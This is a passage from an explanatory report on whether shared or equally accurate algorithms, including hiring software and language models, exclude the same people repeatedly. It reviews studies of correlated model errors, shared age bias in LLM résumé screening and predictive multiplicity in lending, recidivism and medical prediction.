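A model can score thousands of people who never applied for a job, which a recruiter could not easily do. Bommasani and colleagues chose 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 of its models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. Changes in the company's computer systems left results for only 939 applicants. None of them failed with every model, and the least successful person passed 52 models, or about 11%.

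In the strictest sense, pymetrics excluded none of these people. But its models covered many occupations and countries, and someone looking for a finance job in London gains little from passing a model for warehouse work in another country. The researchers tried a more realistic test. For each person, they listed the models used to assess her, then added every model used to assess anyone who shared one of those models with her. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's list to simulate her applying for jobs that similar people apply for.

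In this test, applicants needed to send 25 applications each to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If rejections had been independent, ten would have been enough. The unluckiest people faced much worse odds than the average applicant. If the person who passed 52 of the 495 models applied to ten of them at random, she would have about a one-in-three chance of being rejected by all ten. With 25 applications, she would still have about a 6% chance of being rejected by all of them. Real applicants might need to send even more, because two positions can use the same model, and a pass only means that a recruiter may read the application.

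The simulation also avoids a weakness in the original counts. Someone who gets a job after her first application has no reason to make nine more, so the people who applied ten times probably include an unusually large number whom the models rated poorly. That would push the observed rate above the baseline. In the simulation, the researchers picked people at random and chose the applications for them, and there was still more rejection than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

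### Rejection everywhere without a shared model

Results can depart from independence for an innocent reason, which is that some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose employers share no software at all and judge each application separately. One applicant in six is weak enough to have an 86% chance of rejection at every employer, and the other five have a 33% chance. Each employer then rejects about 41.8% of applicants, the same as the average pymetrics position. The share of people rejected by all four of four employers is:

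(1/6 × 0.86⁴) + (5/6 × 0.33⁴) = 10.1%

For ten employers, the same sum gives 3.7%. The pymetrics figures were 10% and 4%.

The numbers in this example were chosen to fit, so the match is no evidence that applicants really divide this way. It does show that the whole pattern could arise without a shared model, from ordinary differences between people that several employers notice separately.

Toups and colleagues tried the same idea on the commercial systems. They assumed that a fraction of cases is hard for every system and raises each system's usual error rate by the same factor. To match the data, about a quarter of the cases would need error rates about three and a half times as high as usual. They call these values "quite extreme" and conclude that difficulty is only part of the explanation. Much less extreme values are enough in the hiring example, where the weaker applicants are a sixth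 of the total and their risk of rejection is only about twice the average.

In the same study, ten people had labeled each photograph in one set of facial expressions, so the researchers could see which faces were ambiguous. The three systems failed together more often on ambiguous faces. But they also failed together more often than chance predicts on faces that all ten people had labeled alike, so the systems shared some weakness that people did not have.

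In the study's medical test, two dermatologists and two models judged whether the skin growths in 656 photographs were malignant, and their answers were checked against biopsies. Both dermatologists were wrong about 155 of the photographs, or 24%. Given how many errors they made in total, that figure would have been at most 12% if their errors had been independent. The doctors' errors coincided more than the models' did, presumably because the doctors had similar training and found the same photographs misleading. Two experts who look at the same evidence can therefore share many more errors than chance would predict, so an excess of shared errors is not a sign that an algorithm is involved.

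On the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline predicts, while on the lightest skin they did so slightly less often. The doctors' shared errors did not vary significantly with skin tone.

### A comparison with invented applicants

Bommasani and colleagues argue that shared software is responsible. They used hiring data without a single dominant vendor, from an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Between October 2019 and April 2021, Kline's team sent more than 83,000 invented applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies to see whether employers treated Black and white names differently. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days.

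When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed these results, they found almost exactly the number of across-the-board failures that independence predicts. The table gives a selection.

| Applications per invented applicant | No contact from anyone: observed | No contact from anyone: expected | Number of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.2% | 57.7% | 3,105 |
| 3 | 41.6% | 43.8% | 1,070 |
| 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% | 318 |
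| 10 | 3.2% | 6.4% | 124 |
| 15 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 375 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 218 |

The gaps go in both directions and are no bigger than chance would produce. On the study's website, Bommasani and colleagues stress that the baseline was accurate in data from hiring without "centralized algorithmic monocultures". In the paper, they suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive to hiring in which one company assesses everybody.

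The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the experiment removed the differences between applicants that might lead employers to reject the same people. Kline and colleagues wanted employers to respond to a name and little else, so they gave each application a suitable work history of two or three local jobs and chose the school, layout and other details at random. None of the invented applicants belonged to a weaker sixth who would struggle everywhere.

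The applicants in the reanalysis were also not really the same people from one job to the next. The team generally did not send one résumé to several firms, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat applications as coming from one person if they shared a name and certain other features, such as sex, age group and whether the person had a degree. An invented woman who applied to ten firms could therefore have had ten different work histories, whereas a real woman who spent three years nursing her father would have the same gap in every application.

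Some of the firms used personality tests, the part of the process most like the pymetrics games. Kline's team filled in the answers so that every applicant passed. The experiment therefore could not have found a case like that of Kyle Behm, who failed this kind of test at seven companies.

Firms' decisions can also look independent on this measure even when the firms discriminate. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. That bias would raise the share of people who hear nothing from either of two firms by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

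The reanalysis shows that the method does not find homogenization everywhere. If the arithmetic created a false excess, one would probably have appeared here too. But to find out whether shared software makes people more likely to be rejected by every employer they apply to, researchers would need to follow real people who applied to employers with different vendors. The pymetrics study and the Kline experiment also differ in ways unrelated to software. A call from an employer is harder to get than a pass from a screening model, and the pymetrics jobs went up to director level.

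### Three causes that look alike

The pymetrics records don't measure how well anyone would have done the job. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they cannot tell how well the models reflected what employers wanted. A string of rejections could therefore have at least three different causes.

The person might be less suited to the work. If the games measure something that most office jobs require, such as the ability to plan, someone who lacks it will do badly with many models for a good reason. On Creel and Hellman's view, employers might still need to justify excluding her, but they would have a justification.

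She might instead have played badly that day. Someone with a fever or a noisy household could get results that misrepresent her, and every pymetrics model would use them for the next 330 days. Even excellent models that were quite different from one another could all reject her, so a variety of models would do little for her, and she would need another try. Comparing people's first results with their results a year later would give some idea of how common this is.

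The third possibility is that the models share a quirk, as with the Williams graduates. They might all have learned to mark people down for a style of play that happens to be rare among successful employees but has no bearing on the work. This possibility worries Creel and Hellman most, and it would look the same as the other two in the records.

The records also can't show whether the decisions were arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, which depends on whether an employer had good evidence that the method served the employer's aims. Some critics doubt that games can predict success at work at all. If they are right, the employers may have had no good reason for any of these rejections, including those of people who applied only once. The rate of repeated rejection can't show whether the critics are right, because a useless test can give results as consistent as those of an excellent one.

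The evidence about exclusion is stronger, but it concerns something narrower than exclusion from a field of work. The study counts positions rather than employers, and the average employer had 11 positions, so someone with ten rejections may have received several from the same firm. She may also have found a job through an application that didn't involve pymetrics. The figures cover only who got past the software, so they don't show who was hired.

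The baseline also exaggerates how much using varied models could reduce repeated rejections. It shows what would happen if each application came from a different, randomly chosen person, which no choice of software could bring about. Even if every employer used a different model, people unsuited to the work would still be rejected more often than others. Creel's contractualist argument depends on how much exclusion a feasible alternative would remove, and the gap between the pymetrics figures and the baseline is at best an upper limit on that. Hedden and Raghavan accept that shared and varied models will probably exclude different people. To find out whether a shared model excludes the wrong people, someone would have to follow rejected applicants into the jobs they eventually found and see how well they did.

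## Whether a different language model gives a person a second chance

All the models in the pymetrics records came from one company. Employers could instead buy from rival vendors whose products run on different language models (foundation models that work with text). In tests, different language models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so an applicant whom one model misjudges has a worse chance with the next than if their mistakes were unrelated. A different model still helps more than another copy of the same one.

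### Why separately built models make similar mistakes

Developers train a language model in two stages. First, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and most developers draw on the same public sources, such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Then, in post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and give useful answers, often using the same public datasets. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) suggests that these shared resources may give models from different companies the same biases.

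Some models are also built from the same earlier model, because developers often adapt an existing model instead of starting afresh. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that two related Meta models, one of which can also handle pictures, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. It can be hard for outsiders to tell that models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. An employer who bought both models to avoid repeating the same mistakes would have gained almost nothing.

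Models may also become more alike by training on one another's output. *Culture in the Code* (2026) reports that Jathan Sadowski coined the term "Habsburg AI" for systems inbred in this way. It also cites experiments by Shumailov and others, in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text lost the variety of the original. Those experiments tested successive generations of a model, so they do not show that rival companies' models converge for this reason.

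Different models sometimes make the same mistake because of the task itself. A résumé that hides its owner's best qualities could mislead any reader, human or AI. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined models' rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. For two answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.91, so switching models did help. Faulty answer keys were not the main cause of the shared errors, but the data could not separate the effect of similar training text from the effect of the questions.

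### How often models share a wrong answer

The largest study, by Kim and colleagues, used two public collections of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The other collection covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options. There the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

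In the larger set of models, having the same developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same basic design raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. But accurate models shared more wrong answers than inaccurate ones even when they had different developers and designs. If this pattern holds, buying the best model from each of several companies will give less variety as the models improve.

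Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and compared some of the models' ratings with ratings they had made themselves. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Having the same developer made no clear difference here. This result is less certain than the others because nobody knows the right rating for a résumé. If the researchers underrated an applicant, every model that rated her fairly would seem to have made the same mistake.

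The most recent models in the résumé test date from late 2024, but later studies find similar results in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors when models marked work against set criteria, and using each vendor's more expensive models did not remove them. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.96, though only on the narrow task of supplying starting assumptions for small statistical analyses.

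None of these results covers the strongest models now on sale. This may matter less for hiring than for other uses, because a vendor that screens thousands of applications has good reason to use a cheap model.

### Shared quirks or hard questions

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both multiple-choice collections with this in mind. Garg had worked on the earlier study, and Raghavan co-wrote the defence of shared models with Hedden.

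Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from research on exams. They assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability Φ(*aθ* + *d*), where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts *aθ* + *d* into a probability between 0 and 1. They counted only agreement beyond what this formula predicts as a sign of monoculture. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent correlation shrank, and some of it became slightly negative.

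Jo and colleagues demonstrate a weakness in their own method. It estimates a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model shares a blind spot, it labels the questions affected as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed to agree more than expected. When they added other companies' models, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. The same ambiguity affects the independence baseline for hiring records, where ordinary differences between applicants could produce the whole excess.

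Two models can share a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test because both tend to pick the same letter, a cause of shared errors that has no counterpart in hiring. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the biggest pattern in their errors was a tendency to pick certain answer letters, though one small model accounted for most of this pattern.

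A rejected applicant's chance with a second employer depends on how often that employer's model rejects people the first employer's model rejected, whatever the reason for the overlap. The reason matters when choosing a remedy, because a different model will not help someone whose résumé would mislead almost any reader.

### Twenty firms with different models

Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate hiring. Every firm had the same vacancy and interviewed the top quarter of the 60 applicants. If all the firms used one model, 75% of the applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% (0.75 to the twentieth power) would get no interview. With 20 different language models, about 20% got no interview.

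When firms used different models, most of the people whom a single model would have shut out therefore got an interview somewhere. But five or six independent judges would be enough to bring exclusion down to 20%, so the 20 models provided roughly as much variety as five or six independent judges. Some of those who got no interview were probably wrong for the job, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. When firms used only the latest model from each company, slightly more people were left out.

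The first version of the simulation does not show who gets a job. In a second version, 30 firms with one job each hired from the same 60 applicants, and the results matched Peng and Garg's theory. When firms shared a model, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get them at firms they preferred. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job if the firms shared a model, but made it about seven times as high if the firms ranked people at random. When firms used different models, the increase was between these two.

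Other résumé tests show more disagreement. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3) disagreed on 39% of résumés, partly because GPT-5.1 scored more generously. A more generous model helps an applicant if the employer accepts everyone above a fixed score, but not if the employer interviews the top quarter, because her rivals' scores rise too.

Models also sometimes agree because they are right. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better-qualified of two candidates in more than 90% of pairs, but that models had more trouble when the résumés were similar. A second opinion is most useful in those close cases.

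Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* and found a result between the two extremes in the title. The models were similar, but changing the instructions produced some variety. Two employers who use the same model might therefore reach different decisions about the same applicant if they describe the job differently.

### Ten models that all mark older applicants down

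Models might also share a bias against a whole group, so that its members face the same disadvantage whichever vendor an employer uses. Bone and colleagues tested this with ten models from ten developers, including Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Mistral's Ministral 3. All were recent, had freely available weights and were small enough to run on a single specialised chip. The researchers compared each model's "base" version, before post-training, with its finished version.

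The researchers wrote 760 vacancies across 76 occupations that usually require a degree. Each came with two invented candidates, described by name, job title, degree, school, graduation year and a few skills. Each model had to choose which of the two to interview. The researchers then changed the name and graduation year of one candidate to suggest that the person was Black or white, male or female, and under 35 or over 45. That gave eight versions of each candidate, and every model judged each version 20 times.

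Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. If the models' preferences were independent coin tosses, this would happen to about 1% of candidates. If all ten models always agreed, it would happen to about half, because one of the two candidates in each comparison has to lose. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the finished models.

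This is a loose measure of exclusion. All ten models compared the candidate with the same rival, whereas real employers have different pools of applicants, so someone who loses to a strong rival at one firm may face weaker ones at the next. The rate also depends heavily on how the models are asked to judge applicants. When the researchers asked the finished models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, between 47% and 55% of each group counted as excluded. The 17.3% figure is therefore more useful as evidence that post-training makes models agree than as an estimate of how many people they would shut out of work.

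The comparison between groups is more reliable, because the eight versions of a candidate differed only in name and graduation year. Among the finished models, exclusion ranged from 12.2% in the least affected group to 21.7% in the most affected. Age made the most difference, with exclusion averaging 20.1% for the older versions and 14.5% for the younger ones.

Bone and colleagues attribute most of the overall rise to agreement about things like skills and job history. With the effects of name and age averaged out, the correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.377 on average after post-training, while the correlation between their biases rose by only 0.092. They take the first increase as a sign that the finished models are better at finding good applicants. But they judge applicants by how closely the wording of the profile matches that of the vacancy, which may not predict who would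 do the job well.

The gap between age groups must come from bias, but the study does not measure how much comes from bias the models share and how much from bias specific to each model. To see why the shared part matters, suppose ten models judge independently and each rejects younger people half the time. The table gives the share of older people whom at least nine of the ten reject.

| How the models treat older people | Share rejected by at least nine of ten |
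|---|---|
| All ten reject them 50% of the time | 1.1% |
| Five reject them 55% of the time, five 45% | 1.0% |
| All ten reject them 55% of the time | 2.3% |

Biases in opposite directions cancel out, while a small bias in the same direction more than doubles the rate. The finished models resemble the last row because all ten were less likely to choose older candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

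Post-training made the bias against older people worse in eight of the ten models. Versions of one model, Olmo 3, are published from each stage of its training, and most of the change appeared when the model learned to imitate example answers. That stage also did the most to make the model respond to people's skills, so a developer could not simply skip it.

The study included no model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models from eight developers, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It tested for bias by race and sex but not by age. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 3 points at most, and four showed no clear gap. Human employers vary more, as Kline and colleagues found, so an applicant has less chance of escaping a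 bias by applying elsewhere when employers use language models. However, these biases are small, and a developer's next model may not share them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names in 2024, but its GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap in 2026.

### When models gain by choosing differently

Employers sometimes do better if they pursue different people, as in the congestion model of Baek and colleagues. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) ran a simple test of whether software could choose differently on purpose. They asked 16 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 301 people to name something, such as a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some would be rewarded for matching another player, and others for differing. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

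| Reward | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| For matching | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| For differing | 27% | 9% | 4% |

The models responded to the reward, but copies of the same model still matched far too often when matching lost them the prize. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 matched 93% of the time. Using two different models removed most of the problem, which is the best evidence that changing models can matter a great deal.

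In theory the game is easy, because someone who picks a letter of the alphabet at random will differ from the other player 25 times in 26, whatever the other player does. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned choosing something obscure, but two copies that reason alike can settle on the same obscure answer. When the researchers told the models to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, two copies matched only 12% of the time and two different models 4%. The models could therefore vary their answers more than they did. Using a technical setting to make their output more random helped only slightly.

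Agreement about applicants may be harder to avoid than agreement about cities, because employers have a reason to want the strongest applicant, while no city is a better answer than another. Among these models, the pairs that gave similar answers without any reward also tended to match when they were supposed to differ.

### A market in which the favourite fills up

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market for road freight. For 30 days, 50 software agents each picked three haulage companies, or carriers, from a list of 20 in order of preference, and the first with room took the load. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Carriers had limited daily capacity and raised their prices when demand exceeded it.

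On the first day, with GPT, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. Models from all three developers had the same favourite when they faced the same set of carriers. By the last few days, the leading three's share had fallen to 42%, still well above the 18% that random choice would produce. Loads went to other carriers as the favourites filled up, and the favourites' rising prices encouraged agents to try cheap newcomers with no customer ratings. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost ground more slowly but ended up in about the same place. As choices shifted away from the favourites, the average price paid rose by about 80%.

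Dividing the agents among the three developers' models made no clear difference. The leading carriers' final share was 41%, against 46% in a larger set of runs with GPT alone, and chance could explain that gap in so few runs. Showing agents how much room each carrier had left reduced the share to 29%. The models did differ over time. When all the agents ran on Claude, the leading carriers never kept more than about 31%, even though Claude had started with the same favourite.

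Ezaki and colleagues consider the first-day agreement an upper limit, because every agent received the same instructions apart from a stated priority such as cost or reliability, whereas real companies would write their own instructions.

Some of the same limits apply in a hiring market, because employers must look further down their lists when a sought-after applicant turns them down. But every carrier the freight agents could see was still available to them the next day. An employer whose software has rejected an applicant will find her only by going back through the rejected applications, and if 2,404 people have applied, the employer may never need to do that.

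## Whether a reason can be given for choosing among equally accurate models

A lender can defend a rejection by saying that its model is accurate. That defence weakens if the lender could have used an equally accurate model that would have accepted the applicant. Accuracy is a reason to use either model, but it doesn't explain why the lender used the one that rejected her.

Several models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that developers had assumed the search for accuracy would lead to a single best model, and that multiplicity removes this justification for their choice. This is mainly a problem for the view that large decision-makers owe people general reasons, since accuracy is the easiest general reason to give.

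People who worry about repeated exclusion may welcome disagreement between models. Black and colleagues discuss a study of 500,000 credit files, in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points across the three credit bureaus. Citron and Pasquale took this as a sign that many of the scores were arbitrary. But it also means that a borrower with a bad score at one bureau may have a better one at another.

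### Four rules with the same accuracy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* with a small example, adapted here to lending. A lender knows whether each of two statements is true of each of 100 past borrowers, and 25 borrowers fall into each of the four combinations. Borrowers for whom exactly one statement was true repaid, and the rest defaulted. The lender considers only rules that add or subtract points for each true statement and compare the total with a cut-off. No such rule predicts every outcome correctly, and four tie for the best result, 75 out of 100.

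| Facts true of the borrower | What happened | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Defaulted | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Only the second | Repaid | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Only the first | Repaid | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Both | Defaulted | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Any two of these rules disagree about 50 people, and the choice of rule can change the prediction for all 100. Marx and colleagues measure these effects separately. "Discrepancy" is the largest share of predictions that could change if the decider switched to one competing model, which is 50% here. "Ambiguity" is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, which is 100%. They also calculated both for COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend. One model only 1% less accurate than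 the best reversed the prediction for more than 17% of people, and 44% got a different prediction from at least one competing model.

Accuracy limits how often models can disagree. When the answer is yes or no, two models disagree on a person only if one of them is wrong about her, so two models that each misjudge 5% of people can disagree on at most 10%.

A tie can also be a sign of a poor method. In the example, a rule that considered the facts in combination would classify all 100 borrowers correctly. A lender that finds many equally good models should therefore check whether it has considered too narrow a range of models.

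### Where the disagreement comes from

Developers make many choices that hardly affect a model's overall accuracy but do affect whom it accepts. They decide which facts to use, what kind of model to build and how to tune it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that developers base some of these choices on knowledge of the subject and make others by convention. Others are plainly arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. The study *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* compared models tuned to different measures of success. Many of these models gave the same patient quite different risk estimates, although their yes-or-no classifications generally agreed for more than 70% of patients.

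A model also depends on which people are in the training data and what happened to them. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying a loan will sometimes default, and the model will then learn from the default. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, point out that the same borrowers could have had different outcomes, and the same method would then have produced a different model. A lender can use its model to simulate new outcomes for the same borrowers, retrain on those, and see whose predictions change. Predictions tend to change most for people whose chances are close to even and for people who resemble few others in the data.

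### Measuring agreement about one person

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed a measure called self-consistency. It is the chance that two models, drawn at random from the acceptable ones, agree about a particular person. If there are *B* models, of which *B*₀ say no and *B*₁ say yes, self-consistency is:

1 − 2·*B*₀·*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

The part after the minus sign is the share of pairs that disagree. If 100 models split 50 to 50, self-consistency is 1 − 5,000/9,900, or about 0.49. If they split 90 to 10, it is 1 − 1,800/9,900, or about 0.82, even though one model in ten would have reversed the decision. The scale therefore runs from about one half to 1.

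Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on resampled versions of the COMPAS data. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that the models' predictions for them were split more evenly than roughly 82 to 18. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was about 0.5, a nearly even split, so the prediction was in effect random.

A high self-consistency score does not mean that the models are right. If the training data makes every model reject Williams graduates, each of those graduates will have a score of 1.

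### Medical images

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to read medical images. In the main experiments, they trained 50 copies of each of four designs on each of five sets of images, changing only the random starting values of the model's last layer. They counted an image as unstable if the 50 copies did not all give the same diagnosis. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound scans. An image counted as unstable even if 49 of the copies agreed, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of the diagnoses were random.

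The copies may also not have been equally good. One design's accuracy on the ultrasound scans varied by up to 16 percentage points between copies. Lockfisch and colleagues treat these copies as equally valid because the differences were not statistically significant, but the test had only 156 scans. A more sensitive method, which compares two models image by image, distinguished many more of the copies. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best one, although the best of 50 copies always owes some of its lead to luck. A hospital choosing among such copies may have too little data to tell which is best, and collecting more test images could give it a reason to choose.

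*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* argues that many clinical models are developed from datasets too small to give stable risk estimates for individuals, yet most give a single number without showing how uncertain it is.

Better models may reduce the problem. Black and colleagues expected more complex models to disagree more, even if more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a small and a large version of one design and found little change on three of the five sets of images. On the other two, the larger version was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of stable images rose by about 10 and 13 points.

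### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a study of RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative scoring systems of similar accuracy from records of 17,542 releases and tested them on the people released in 2019. On average, two systems agreed about 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off.

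Singh and Castillo also calculated how much the models could have disagreed. For a given number of errors, models disagree most when their errors are spread evenly over everyone, and least when they all misjudge the same people. If each of 78 models misjudged 35% of people, about the error rate of the study's basic models, average agreement could be as low as 54%. Actual agreement was far higher because the models' errors largely overlapped.

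That overlap makes the choice between the models easier to justify, because the choice doesn't change the result for most people. But where good models mostly agree, using a variety of them also brings less benefit.

The contrast with COMPAS is smaller than it first seems. Singh and Castillo's models disagreed about roughly 30% of people, while the closest comparable figure from Marx and colleagues is 44%. Marx and colleagues searched systematically for models that would reverse each prediction, whereas Singh and Castillo used a limited pool. Every model in that pool had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation. Singh and Castillo suggest that these conditions may have helped keep the models in agreement.

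### Whether the difference reaches the decision

If a person makes the final decision, differences between models may not affect the outcome. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict who would be admitted, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

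When the models disagreed about an applicant, showing officers the higher score raised the applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The officers seem to have relied mainly on the rest of the application.

The result doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. Only about 4% of this group were admitted, and the data are compatible with an increase of about 1 percentage point, which would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The university also used the scores only as advice, never to eliminate anyone, so its model had far less influence than one used by an employer who reads only the recommended applications.

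### Choosing by a further criterion

Black and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what a model must do besides predict well, and to write down why. They call this list of requirements a "meta-rule". In their example, a lending model must be more than 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and accept a similar share of good borrowers in each demographic group. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes making one such requirement a legal duty. Companies would have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using one with discriminatory effects.

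A lender choosing among equally accurate models has a real reason to prefer one that treats groups more equally, and it can give that reason to a rejected borrower. The reason has nothing to do with her and may not comfort her much, but she had no right to the model that happened to favour her. Large deciders arguably owe people this kind of general justification.

However, many models may meet all the requirements. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* cites research in which adding requirements did not eliminate multiplicity in deep learning, the method behind most large models. It also cites a proof that some multiplicity is inevitable when data is finite.

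Singh and Castillo would choose among the 78 models separately for each prisoner, using whichever gives the lowest risk score. Their reason is the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. The method raised accuracy from 64.6% with their basic models to 71.2%. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled as risky fell from 43% to 28%, but the share of reoffenders labeled as safe rose from 17% to 31%. Part of the gain in accuracy arose because the basic models tended to overestimate risk. More than half of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data.

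The most favourable score also depends on how many models are in the pool, since adding a model can lower a prisoner's risk score but never raise it. Using the most favourable score would not work in most hiring, because if an employer gave every applicant her best score from 78 models, everyone's score would rise but the number of jobs would stay the same. The rule suits decisions in which leniency towards one person does not disadvantage another.

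### Averaging the models

Another option is to combine the models into an ensemble by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. If 90 of 100 models would reject an applicant, a vote is sensible because it ensures that the random seed alone doesn't decide her application. But if the models split 51 to 49, a slightly different set of models could reverse the result. Cooper and colleagues therefore conclude that voting alone cannot overcome arbitrariness.

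An employer that keeps only the result of the models' vote has a single system that always gives the same answer to the same application, but that answer doesn't show whether the vote was 51 to 49 or unanimous. George and colleagues ask whether a method for selecting a model resolves multiplicity or "merely" hides it, and voting hides it when the vote is close.

Everyone who uses the vote also gets the same result for a given person. If ten employers buy the same ensemble and 51 of its 100 models would reject an applicant, all ten employers will reject her. If each employer instead picked one of the 100 models independently and at random, her chance of being rejected by all ten would be about 0.1%. Black and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest that private employers and lenders might each pick a good model at random. They think voting is better suited to governments, which have a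 special duty to be consistent.

Some disagreements between models contain information that a plain vote does not use. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) look for groups of cases on which two models disagree, use data held back from training to check which model has done worse on them, and correct that model. They repeat this until the models mostly agree, and can then build one simpler model that imitates the result. This is better than voting because it settles disagreements with evidence that an applicant could be told about. But the method still produces a single verdict, and comparing models this way cannot reveal a bias that they all share.

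### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Developers can also set software to make no decision when the models disagree. Cooper and colleagues set a minimum self-consistency of 0.75 and left everyone below it to some other process. On a census income dataset, single models misclassified 17% of people. With the minimum in place, the error rate was 8% among the people who received a decision and close to 40% among those set aside, so disagreement was a good guide to which cases the models handled badly.

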